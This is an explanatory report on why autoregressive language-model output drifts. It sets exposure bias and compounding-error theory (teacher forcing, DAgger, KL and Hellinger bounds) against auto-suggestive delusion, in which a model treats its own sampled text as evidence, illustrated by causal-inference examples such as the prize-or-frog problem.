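# Exposure bias and auto-suggestive delusion: two explanations of drift in autoregressive generation

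## How generated text drifts, and two explanations for it

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are the units of text the program handles, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. To write a reply, the program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) applies the term to models ranging from simple ones of short word sequences to transformers, the type of network behind today's chat assistants.

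Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, including its mistakes, and long outputs often end up false, repetitive or off task. Researchers have offered two explanations. The first, exposure bias, is that the model learned to continue text written by people and is inaccurate when it continues its own. The second, auto-suggestive delusion, is that the model treats its own output as evidence about a fact or an author, although it produced that output without information about either.

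### One sentence, token by token

Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "The paper is by Maxwell", with each word counted as one token. The training program gives the model the prefix (the text so far) "The", and the model puts most of its probability on "letter" and a little on "paper". The program adjusts the model so that "paper" will get more probability next time. It then supplies the prefix "The paper", even though the model favoured "letter". After "The paper is by", the model might put 30 percent on "Faraday" and 10 percent on "Maxwell". The program scores the model only on the 10 percent, and the next prefix still contains "Maxwell". This procedure, in which the earlier tokens always come from the training data, is called teacher forcing.

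When the trained model generates text, the prefix consists of the words it has already produced, rather than the correct words supplied during training. This is called free-running sampling. The table shows a run in which the model samples "letter" as the second word and "Faraday" as the fifth.

| Word to predict | Prefix under teacher forcing | Prefix in free-running sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Second | The | The |
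| Third | The paper | The letter |
| Fourth | The paper is | The letter is |
| Fifth | The paper is by | The letter is by |
| Sixth | The paper is by Maxwell | The letter is by Faraday |

A program can also take the most likely token at each step instead of drawing one at random. The right-hand column would still fill with the model's own words.

Teacher forcing follows from the goal of training, which is to make the training text as probable as possible under the model. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the true tokens before it, so calculating it requires the true prefixes, as Schmidt points out. As a result, training never scores the model on how it continues a prefix like "The letter is by Faraday" unless that prefix appears in the training text.

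### Three forms of drift

Drift is a growing departure, over the length of an output, from correctness, from the intended task or from the intended character. It takes several forms, of which three will recur:

- **A false statement that the model later defends.** A model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a paper, and its later sentences treat the guess as settled, an example from Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*.
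- **A loop.** The output falls into a phrase and stays there, as in "I dont know. I dont know. I dont know.", a string that Schmidt cites from work by Holtzman and colleagues.
- **A character that changes over a conversation.** An assistant starts out as a patient tutor, gives one curt answer, and twenty replies later is curt throughout.

### Exposure bias: inaccurate on unfamiliar text

Suppose a free-running model draws "by" twice and the prefix reads "The paper is by by". Hardly anyone has ever written this, so the model had little practice continuing it during training. The next token is more likely to be a poor one, which would move the prefix even further from anything a competent writer would produce. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) describes this cycle. The result is compounding error, in which errors make further errors more likely and the total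 grows faster than the number of steps (in the worst case, with the square of the length).

A prefix can be grammatical and still unfamiliar to the model. A summary that has drifted from its subject, or a proof with an error in its third line, may consist of well-formed sentences in a combination that never appeared in the training text. On this account, drift depends on how accurate the model is on such prefixes. Teacher forcing neither measures this accuracy nor directly improves it.

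Arora and colleagues list repetition, incoherence and hallucination (fluent statements without a basis in fact) among the faults that researchers have attributed to exposure bias. They report that researchers still dispute how much it contributes to these faults, and they argue that it matters a good deal.

### Auto-suggestive delusion: right about people, wrong about the model

Suppose a model writes "The paper is by Maxwell" about a paper that somebody else wrote. The prefix is now false, but it is ordinary English, and the model may have learned from thousands of sentences like it. Poor accuracy on unfamiliar text therefore hardly explains why the next paragraph praises Maxwell's style.

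The other explanation starts from the people who wrote the training text. Someone who wrote "The paper is by Maxwell" had usually seen the title page. That knowledge is a hidden variable, meaning that it shaped the sentence without appearing in it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a writer's intention and emotional state as other examples, and the writer's identity is also one. People mostly write names they have reason to think are correct, so a name in a human text is good evidence of who wrote the paper. A model that fits its training text well will have learned this, and after "The paper is by Maxwell" it will raise the probability of words about Maxwell and his work.

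Those predictions are right for text by a person who had seen the title page. But if the model samples the name itself, from a distribution that gave "Maxwell" a 10 percent probability, the name is no evidence of who wrote the paper, because the draw didn't depend on the real author. The model still receives the same tokens as before and makes the same predictions, so a guess with a 10 percent probability becomes a premise for the text that follows. In writing on the subject, "false belief" refers to this shift in the probabilities, and the argument doesn't depend on whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense.

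Suppose a thermometer on a wall reads 30 degrees. Someone who walks in and sees it learns that the room is hot, because the room's heat raised the reading. They are right to use conditioning, which means updating their beliefs on an observed value as evidence about its causes. Someone who got the same reading by closing a warm hand around the bulb learns nothing about the room. For them the reading is an intervention, a value they set themselves (written do(x), for "set x"), so it isn't evidence about the causes that would normally produce it. The delusion is to treat an intervention as an observation, for example by warming the bulb and then concluding from the reading that the room is hot.

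An intervention still has effects, and one can learn from them. If a thermostat takes its signal from the thermometer, a person who warms the bulb by hand can correctly predict that the heating will switch off, and can learn from the click whether the thermostat works. Ortega and colleagues likewise say that one learns nothing from one's own actions, only from what follows them. In a dialogue, the model's own tokens are actions and the user's tokens are observations. If the model writes "Maxwell" and the user replies "No, it was Faraday", only the user's reply is evidence of who it was.

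Their paper opens with an invented conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos. The assistant agrees, but says cheeseburgers again when next asked. In their interpretation, the assistant treats its own sentence about cheeseburgers as a fact about the menu. The dialogue is an illustration and proves little, because a model that gave too little weight to corrections would produce the same lines.

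Either explanation can account for each of the three forms of drift, so a transcript alone doesn't show which one is responsible. In the case of the loop, the exposure-bias account is that a phrase repeated three times in a row is unusual text, and the model continues it badly. On the delusion account, three repetitions are good evidence of an author who repeats things, so a fourth becomes more probable, and a fifth more probable again. This pattern, in which an early action recurs indefinitely because each repetition counts as further evidence for it, is called latching. The curt tutor also has two possible explanations. On the exposure-bias account, a tutor who is patient and then abruptly rude may be so rare in the training text that the model has no accurate way to continue. The delusion account relies on a point made by Douglas and colleagues, that in data from many different agents,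 what an agent does is evidence about which agent it is. One curt answer in a human conversation suggests a curt person, so a model that produced such an answer by chance will go on to predict a curt person's next reply.

### Where the names come from

"Teacher forcing" is the oldest of the terms. Williams and Zipser used it for recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into their later computation, in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). In the sentence that introduces the name, quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they describe replacing a unit's actual output with the "teacher signal" in everything the network computes afterwards. The contrasting term, "free-running", was in use by 2016, when *Professor Forcing* presented a way to train a network so that its behaviour in that mode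 is hard to tell apart from its behaviour in "teacher forcing mode".

Two groups described the resulting mismatch in 2015. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues at Google (*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*) warned that an early mistake can put the model in a state it never met in training, where the mistake quickly grows. They proposed scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes, but did not name the problem. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook (*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*) called it exposure bias, because the model is exposed only to the training data, not to its own predictions. Neither group claimed to have discovered the problem, and both cited earlier work on sequences of decisions, in particular SEARN (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009), a method that already let a model use its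 own predictions during training.

Later authors have often used "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably. Schmidt objects that exposure bias is a symptom and that teacher forcing is its cause, if it has one. In this report, "exposure bias" means the mismatch between the two kinds of prefix together with the errors it causes.

The idea of the delusion came separately from control theory, where the problem was how to build an agent that must act before it knows what environment it is in. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, argued that an agent's observations carry information about the environment but its own actions don't, so it has to handle the two differently when it updates its beliefs. In a companion paper, *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) write that "it does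 not make any sense to use one's own actions to do inference", and explain why with the example of a statistician. She fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate a new sample. She would never add that sample to her data, since it only reflects what she already believed. If the sample is then fed back to the source of the data, which generates new data in response, she should learn from the response, taking into account the sample she provided, but still learn nothing from the sample itself.

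In a 2021 report, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind extended the argument to large sequence models, including language models, and called the problem auto-suggestive delusion. They credit the two earlier papers with identifying it first, and they work through a minimal example with two boxes, a prize and a frog. Douglas and colleagues later restated the idea for chat assistants and supplied the Maxwell example.

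### Why the difference matters

The two faults should respond differently as training improves. Schmidt treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise, and observes that a model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under ordinary teacher forcing. If a model matched the distribution of human text exactly, it would generate prefixes like the ones it was trained on, and there would be no exposure bias. Real models don't match it exactly, so some exposure bias may remain at any given size, but it should shrink as the fit improves.

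The delusion would persist even in a model that fit its data perfectly. Such a model would generate "Maxwell" as often as its information warranted, then continue as a person who knew the author to be Maxwell would. Each sentence would be consistent with the one before, even though somebody else wrote the paper. Ortega and colleagues state that when there is a hidden variable, the bias persists no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has. Douglas and colleagues likewise conclude that a larger model with more examples of the same data would not remove it.

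This claim applies only to variables that stay hidden. A larger model may have learned who wrote the paper from another document, in which case it doesn't need to guess and has no guess to treat as evidence. A prompt that includes the title page has the same effect. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the text reveals what the expert knew, and a good deal where the text is vague and the model cannot check. Greater scale could therefore make delusions rarer without changing the mechanism that produces them.

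The remedies differ too. Improving the model's accuracy on the prefixes it will actually meet helps in principle against exposure bias. To correct the delusion, training has to stop the model from treating its own words as evidence of the knowledge that normally lies behind such words. Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on the model's own outputs can do this, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in making chat assistants, may owe part of its benefit to it. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on a web full of its own text will only confirm its delusions. The two positions are compatible because the retraining that Douglas and colleagues have in mind includes outside feedback on how each output turned out, so a wrong "Maxwell" appears in the data together with its consequences. Text that the model merely rereads lacks this correction.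 Douglas and colleagues demonstrate their approach only with small models and simple games, and say they hope it extends to language models.

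## Theory of compounding error

Much of the mathematics of exposure bias comes from research on robots and video games. In imitation learning, researchers record an expert, such as a driver, and train a program (the learner) to choose the action the expert chose in each state. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded state as a separate prediction problem. For a language model, the expert is whoever wrote the training text, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Results from imitation learning therefore apply to text, though not always exactly.

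### How one slip can spoil the rest

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the bound on how many more points a cloned learner loses than the expert grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action, on average, in a fraction e of the states in the expert's recordings. It then acts alone for T steps, losing one point for each wrong action, while the expert would have lost none.

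Until its first mistake, the learner acts exactly as the expert would, so it stays in states the expert would visit. The chance that the first mistake falls on a given step is therefore at most the error rate at that step, and these chances add up to at most e × T over the whole run. After the mistake, the learner may be in a state that never occurred in training, where nothing limits its error rate. In the worst case, every later action is also wrong, and the run contains up to T mistakes. Multiplying the chance of a first mistake by this maximum gives a bound of e × T² on the expected number of mistakes.

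With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes. A learner whose error rate stayed at 0.001 throughout would make 0.1 mistakes on average. To average 10, the learner must never recover from a mistake, and all the risk of an initial mistake must fall on the first step (a 10 percent chance there and none later, which still averages 0.001 per step). If the risk is the same at every step and the learner never recovers, the average is about 4.9 mistakes.

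Errors can grow quadratically even in very simple tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen and give its exact formula. The same formula describes a learner that has two symbols available and must write the same one at every step. It copies the last symbol it wrote and miscopies once in a thousand steps on average. After a miscopy, every symbol is wrong until a second miscopy restores the right one. Over 100 steps, the learner writes 4.7 wrong symbols on average. Under teacher forcing, where the previous symbol is always correct, its error rate would be 0.001.

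Arora and colleagues apply these bounds to language models. Their per-step error, e, is the gap between the log probabilities of an ideal writer and those of the model, averaged over human-written prefixes. Over T steps of free-running generation, they put the total gap between e × T, if errors don't compound, and e × T² in the worst case. They report near-quadratic growth in GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The bounds do not strictly carry over, because the original proof requires a loss of at most 1 per step and log loss has no upper limit. The lower bound is also an assumption, since a model's own prefixes could be easier to continue than human ones.

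### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues showed how to reduce the growth to linear. They measure the error rate e on the states the learner itself reaches, and define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The learner's extra cost is then at most u × e × T.

To see why, imagine a series of runs in which the learner takes the first k steps and the expert takes the rest, from k = 0 (all expert) to k = T (all learner). Raising k by one gives the learner one more step, in a state reached by its own actions. This adds at most u, and only if the learner errs on that step. Adding up the T differences gives the bound.

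The bound now depends on the size of u. A driver who finds the car a metre off course can steer back within a few seconds, so u is small, but no driver can recover a car that has gone over a cliff. If a mistake adds at most three points before the expert is back on course, the earlier numbers give a bound of 0.3 mistakes. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as 100 and the bound is 10 again. Both kinds of mistake occur in text. After "The paper is by by", a competent writer can add "Maxwell" and carry on, having wasted one word, but a writer who has announced a proof of a false theorem can recover only by taking the announcement back.

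To obtain a learner with a low error rate on its own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

1. Train a learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new learner on everything so far, and repeat from step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can take over some steps so that a poor learner doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach. After the last round, DAgger keeps the learner that does best in validation. Ross and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions on the loss, a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T is enough for a linear guarantee. DAgger also outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

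The e in this guarantee is the error rate of the best single learner on all the states collected, including those reached through the learner's mistakes, and it may be higher than the error rate on the expert's recordings. If no available learner can handle both kinds of state, the linear bound can still be large. DAgger also needs an expert available during training. For a language model, somebody would have to supply the right next token after each of an enormous number of flawed prefixes.

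### What teacher forcing already limits

The quadratic bound is a worst case that applies when only a learner's rate of wrong actions is known. Language models train on log loss, which gives a stronger guarantee, and the best reply to the exposure-bias account relies on that guarantee.

Let P be the probability of a text in the training distribution and Q its probability under the model. Both are products of token probabilities, so the logarithm of P/Q is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over texts drawn from P gives the chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P that is zero only when the two are identical:

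KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over positions 1 to T, of the average excess loss at that position on prefixes drawn from P

The excess loss is the model's log loss minus the lowest loss any model could achieve. Every term on the right is measured under teacher forcing, because the prefixes come from the training distribution. Q, on the left, is also the distribution of texts the model produces when it samples freely. Low excess loss under teacher forcing therefore limits how far free-running output can depart from human text, even though the model was never trained on its own prefixes.

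Teacher forcing never tests the model on a prefix like "The paper is by by", but the model can only generate that prefix if it gives some probability to a second "by" after "The paper is by". That leaves less probability for the words people do write there, which raises the teacher-forced loss.

An excess loss of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to 0.1 nats over 1,000 tokens (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). If a fault such as a collapse into a loop never occurs in the training texts, it can occur in at most 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5 percent, of the model's texts. For any yes-or-no property of a text, including faults that people also commit, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in frequency between the training texts and the model's texts to the square root of 0.1/2, or about 22 percentage points.

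This limit is useful only when the model fits human text closely. At an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the sum over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, and the limit on the probability of a fault that people never commit rises to 99.995 percent, which is too high to be useful. Even an excess of 0.0001 nats per token, which looks negligible on a loss curve, allows the fault in nearly one text in ten. Nobody can calculate the excess loss of a real language model exactly, because that would require the true probabilities of human text.

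The quadratic bound also holds, in a modified form. If 9.5 percent of texts go wrong at the first token and stay wrong for all 1,000, the average is 95 bad tokens per text, close to the 100 that e × T² gives for e = 0.0001. For a given excess loss per token, the chain rule implies that the chance of a text going wrong at all can grow at most in proportion to its length, but it doesn't limit how many bad tokens follow once a text has gone wrong.

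In the limiting case, the model's next-token probabilities are exactly right after every prefix that can occur in the training distribution. The excess losses are then all zero, so P and Q are identical, and samples of any length follow the training distribution. Such a model has no exposure bias because it gives probability zero to every token that would lead to a foreign prefix, though its predictions could still be wrong after a foreign prefix that a user typed in.

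This result requires that the prompts come from the same distribution as in training and that the program sample from the model's unaltered probabilities. Many programs instead truncate the probabilities by discarding unlikely tokens, or sharpen them by making likely tokens even likelier. For example, if each day in a weather log independently has a 70 percent chance of being dry, a perfect model will give "dry" a probability of 70 percent every day. A program that always takes the most likely token will then write "dry" forever, although the chance that a given 100 days are all dry is only about 3 in 10 quadrillion. The model's probabilities are correct, so the loop is caused by how the program chooses tokens.

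### When longer sequences carry no penalty

The chain-rule sum grows with sequence length if the excess loss per token stays the same. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under certain conditions the guaranteed upper bound on this loss per token falls as sequences get longer, just fast enough to cancel the growth.

Minimising the log loss amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation over whole sequences: among the candidate models, training picks the one that makes the n recorded sequences most probable. Classical statistics then limits the distance between the learner's sequences and the expert's. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, which, like the KL divergence, is zero for identical distributions, but which can't exceed 2. If the expert is among the candidates, then with probability 1 − δ this distance is at most

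2 × log(number of candidates / δ) / n

The sequence length T doesn't appear in the limit on error. A longer sequence gives training more chances to distinguish a good candidate from a bad one, provided that every step uses the same parameters. If the limit is 0.1 for the whole sequence, each step's share is 0.001 at 100 steps and 0.0001 at 1,000.

For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that the learner falls short of the expert by at most 4R times this distance, where R is the largest total score a sequence can earn. The proof uses the fact that the chance of learner and expert disagreeing at least once is the same whichever of them is acting, because both follow the same path up to the first disagreement. The error therefore doesn't grow when the states come from the learner instead of the expert. The table shows how the bound on the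 shortfall depends on length for a fixed number of recordings.

| How the task is scored | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole sequence | Independent of length | Proportional to length |
| One point available at every step | Proportional to length | Proportional to the square of length |

The quadratic penalty remains in the bottom right corner, where each step has its own parameters, learned from only n examples. Transformers use the same parameters at every step, so they belong in the middle column.

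The table assumes a deterministic expert, but people don't always write the same word after the same prefix, so it is somewhat too favourable for text. With a random expert, the guarantee for a single overall score is still independent of length, but it improves only with the square root of n. If every step earns a point, the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy can again grow with the square of the length. The growth returns to linear when no single action changes the expected total by much, a condition close to the small u of Ross and colleagues. Foster and colleagues also prove that, when the expert is among the candidates and steps share parameters, no interactive method, including DAgger, can beat these guarantees in every case. But they construct special cases where interaction helps a great deal, such as when the expert's first move is hard to imitate but a wrong first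 move is easy to correct.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between learner and expert did not noticeably widen with longer runs. In the task closest to language, the learner had to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and the gap did grow with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the task rather than to compounding, since longer strings require a more complex expert, and they show that the weights of the expert networks grow with string length. This evidence is indirect, because weight size is only a proxy for complexity and compounding would also have produced a gap that widens with length.

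### When no candidate fits the data

All these guarantees assume that some candidate model matches the expert exactly. A language model of limited size probably cannot match all the text on the internet, and a small model trained to copy a large one may be unable to match its teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) finds that the length penalty returns when no candidate matches exactly. It compares the trained model with the best available candidate by their squared Hellinger distances from the data. Under the log loss, the trained model's squared distance can be larger by a factor that grows in proportion to the sequence length, even with unlimited data.

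A made-up example shows how training can favor the worse of two models. Suppose texts are 1,000 tokens long. Model A imitates people perfectly except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives every correct token half the probability it should. Model B produces gibberish 5.8 percent of the time, whatever the prompt, and is otherwise perfect. Most users would prefer A. But A's errors add 0.69 nats to the log loss for each token on the bad prompt, which averages 0.069 nats per text across all prompts. B's gibberish adds only 0.060 nats per text, so training selects B. If the texts were 100 tokens long, A's errors would add only 0.007 nats per text, and training would select A.

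This penalty is hard to remove. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no training objective that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid the linear factor in every case. They concede that the misfit in their example shrinks exponentially with length, which is a weakness in the proof. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps the factor constant, but it compares each candidate's probabilities for whole sequences with those of every other candidate, which takes far too much computation to be practical. If a standard assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with length, even for a simple class of models.

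The penalty also depends on the kind of misfit. Foster and colleagues show that it vanishes if the best candidate is close to the expert by a stricter measure, which becomes very large when a model gives some texts far too little probability, as A does. So the theory allows for exposure bias in real language models but doesn't determine how large it is. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) also separates easy from hard imitation problems mainly by misfit. It adds that behaviour cloning recovers the expert, given unlimited and sufficiently varied data, when all the relevant variables are observed. This last condition matters for the other explanation of drift, auto-suggestive delusion.

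### A constant error rate is a different claim

The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun makes a better-known argument about long outputs. In posts reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defines e as the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of length T is then correct with probability (1 − e)^T, which falls exponentially as T grows. He argues that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves after about 70 tokens if e is 1 percent, and after about 700 if e is 0.1 percent.

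LeCun's formula, in which the probability of an error-free output falls exponentially with length, holds even for a model with no exposure bias. Exposure bias requires the error rate to rise after an error. Suppose a typist has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a wrong key at each stroke, whatever is already on the page. The probability of a flawless page still falls exponentially with its length, but the expected number of wrong keys grows only in proportion to the length. Writers on exposure bias sometimes treat the two ideas as the same. Rohatgi and colleagues, for example, cite LeCun among those who suspect that error amplification is a fundamental limitation.

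Two models that generate 100-token texts illustrate the difference. The first has an error rate of 0.001 at every token. The second starts at the same rate, but after its first error the rate jumps to 0.5 and stays there. Both produce a flawless text with probability 0.999^100, or 90.5 percent, because this probability depends only on the error rate before the first error. However, the first model averages 0.1 errors per text and the second about 2.5. One therefore cannot detect exposure bias by counting flawless texts and has to look at what happens after an error.

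LeCun's formula has problems as a forecast about real systems. Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether generation might instead correct itself.

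The prediction changes most when the model can recover from errors. Suppose it leaves the right track with probability 0.001 per step and, once off, returns with probability 0.05 per step. Over a long text it will be on track about 98 percent of the time (0.05 divided by 0.051), and this share does not fall as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes testing whether this kind of curve fits better than LeCun's in real systems where a checker, such as the proof-verification program Lean, rejects invalid steps and the model tries again.

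## Theory of inference from one's own output

A model can match its training text exactly and still go wrong when it writes, if the people who wrote that text knew something the text leaves out. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### The prize-or-frog problem

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. Somebody records many rounds, noting which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Half the entries read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize".

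A model trained on this record gives each box a probability of 1/2 and then, whichever box comes up, predicts "prize" with certainty. These predictions are correct about the expert, because anyone who sees the expert open box 1 should be certain that the prize is inside.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box from its 50:50 distribution, say box 1. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, as it would have for box 2, but half of the boxes it picks will contain the frog.

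Bayes' rule shows where the false certainty comes from. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is the hidden variable, and let a be the box opened. After the expert opens box a, the probability of each arrangement is

P(θ | a) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) / (the sum of the same product over both arrangements)

P(θ) is 1/2. P(a | θ) is the chance that someone who knows the arrangement opens box a, so it is 1 if the prize is in box a and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by this likelihood moves all the probability to the arrangement in which the opened box holds the prize.

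That factor describes the expert. A model that picks at random opens box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is. With its own 1/2 in place of the expert's 1 and 0, the factor is the same for both arrangements and cancels out:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

The chance of finding the prize in box 1 is then 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2, which is also 1/2.

The model can still learn from what it finds. Let o stand for the contents of the opened box, and let ∝ mean "equal after scaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1". The two ways of updating are

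- conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening and conditioning differ only in the factor P(a | θ). If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, intervening gives the right answer, that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives zero for both arrangements, because an expert never opens a box with a frog in it. A real network would still produce some prediction after "box 1, frog", but its training never covered that prefix. So a delusion can lead a model into exposure bias, because the model first becomes falsely certain and then faces an unfamiliar prefix when the world doesn't match its belief.

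### Observing a value and setting it

The hidden arrangement affects both what the expert chooses and what the expert finds. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. Esanu's *Scrutinizing the foundations* uses Pearl and Mackenzie's definition of confounding as anything that makes P(Y | X) differ from P(Y | do(X)).

A general rule for calculating the effect of an intervention appears in Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, with an example of a farmer and a lawn sprinkler. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and water from either source makes the pavement slippery. A sprinkler that has run for ten minutes is a clue to the season, and therefore to the rain, unless the farmer turned it on herself. The probability of everything together is a product with one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

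P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(slippery | sprinkler, rain)

To calculate what happens when she sets the sprinkler, she deletes the factor P(sprinkler | season) and keeps the rest. In the prize-or-frog problem, the factor to delete is P(a | θ).

Engineers who design controllers rarely make this mistake. Ortega and colleagues observe that these engineers treat an action as a setting chosen from outside the model, with no probability of its own, so the factor never enters their calculations. An early paper, *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010), describes the aim as predicting observations given actions as their causes, instead of predicting both observations and actions. A sequence model predicts everything in the same way, so it includes the factor automatically.

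Deciding which factor to delete requires knowing what causes what, and the record may not be enough to establish this. Ortega and colleagues reverse the order of events so that the choice comes first and determines where the prize is, as if a host put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen. The record would look the same, with a prize in every entry, but a randomly chosen box would now always contain the prize, so certainty would be justified.

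Fiction works like the reversed game. A novelist who writes "The detective's name was Maxwell" makes it true by writing it, so a model that samples this sentence and calls the detective Maxwell from then on has made no mistake.

### The same inference in text

Ortega and colleagues adapt their argument to language with a four-word sequence. A user supplies the first and third words, and the model supplies the second and must then predict the fourth.

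They don't specify the words, so this example uses a short restaurant review. The user types "Service", the model adds "friendly", and the user types "prices". The hidden variable is whether the user enjoyed the evening, and it largely determines whether the next word is "fair" or "steep". The table gives made-up probabilities that a model might have learned from real reviews, half of them written by satisfied customers.

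| Step in the review | Satisfied customer | Dissatisfied customer |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "friendly" after "Service" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Writes "prices" next | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Writes "steep" next | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If a customer had written all three words, the probability that the customer was satisfied would be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or two-thirds, and "steep" would have a probability of 0.4. But the model wrote "friendly", and it had no information about the evening. Without the factor for "friendly", the probability of a satisfied customer falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one-third, and the probability of "steep" rises to 0.6. The user's word "prices" was the only real evidence, and it suggested a bad evening, but the model's own word outweighed it in the first calculation.

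Treating "friendly" as an intervention only removes it as evidence of how the evening went. The word stays in the review, so the fourth word must still fit the first three, and the probability of each possible fourth word can depend on all of them.

The theory can explain the invented dialogue in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers only with an extra assumption about how much weight each statement carries. When the customer asks about the menu again, the context contains the assistant's "cheeseburgers", the customer's "tacos" and the assistant's "tacos". If the assistant's two statements carry equal weight, they cancel out, and conditioning gives the same answer as intervening. But the assistant would return to cheeseburgers if, in the training text, staff know the menu better than customers and sometimes agree with them out of politeness. Suppose the assistant's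 first statement favours cheeseburgers by 9 to 1, the customer's correction favours tacos by 3 to 1, and the polite agreement favours neither. Starting from even odds, conditioning favours cheeseburgers by 3 to 1, while intervening favours tacos by 3 to 1. Ortega and colleagues do not give any such weights.

The "Maxwell" example from Douglas and colleagues is simpler because nobody replies. Suppose again that the model gave the name a 10 percent probability before writing it, and that people who name a paper's author are right 98 percent of the time. If a person had written the name, the probability that Maxwell was the author would rise from 10 to 98 percent. It should stay at 10 percent after the model's own guess, but the model continues as if it were 98. If the original 10 percent was accurate, then in nine out of ten texts where the model names Maxwell, it wrongly credits him with the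 paper, as confidently as if it had checked.

Douglas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a stock trader who buys before every rise and sells before every fall, using information missing from the record of trades. A model trained on the record predicts a profit after every trade, including the trades it picks at random.

The theory explains why a wrong guess persists, but not why the model makes it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that ordinary training objectives would lead a model to produce errors even if its training text contained none. In a talk of the same title, Vempala adds that later training encourages confident guessing when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. Imitation also contributes, according to the Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. People rarely ask about things they already know, so a model that copies how often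 they ask will ask too little and guess what it doesn't know.

### Why more data doesn't remove it

Ortega and colleagues claim that neither a more expressive model nor more data would remove the bias. The reason is easier to see if the expert is fallible. If the expert opens the right box only 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the entries in the record contain frogs. With more data, the model's estimate of the chance of a prize approaches 90 percent. That estimate is correct when the expert chooses the box, but a box picked at random still has only a 50 percent chance of containing the prize.

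No analysis of the record alone can show that a random pick would find a prize 50 percent of the time. Imagine another game in which both boxes hold prizes nine times out of ten and frogs the rest of the time, and the person opening them doesn't know what is inside. The record would be statistically identical, with each box opened half the time and a prize in 90 percent of entries, but a random pick in this game would find a prize 90 percent of the time. No amount of this data can show which game produced it. To tell them apart, the model needs either an assumption about what causes what or some rounds in which it makes the picks and gets the results as input.

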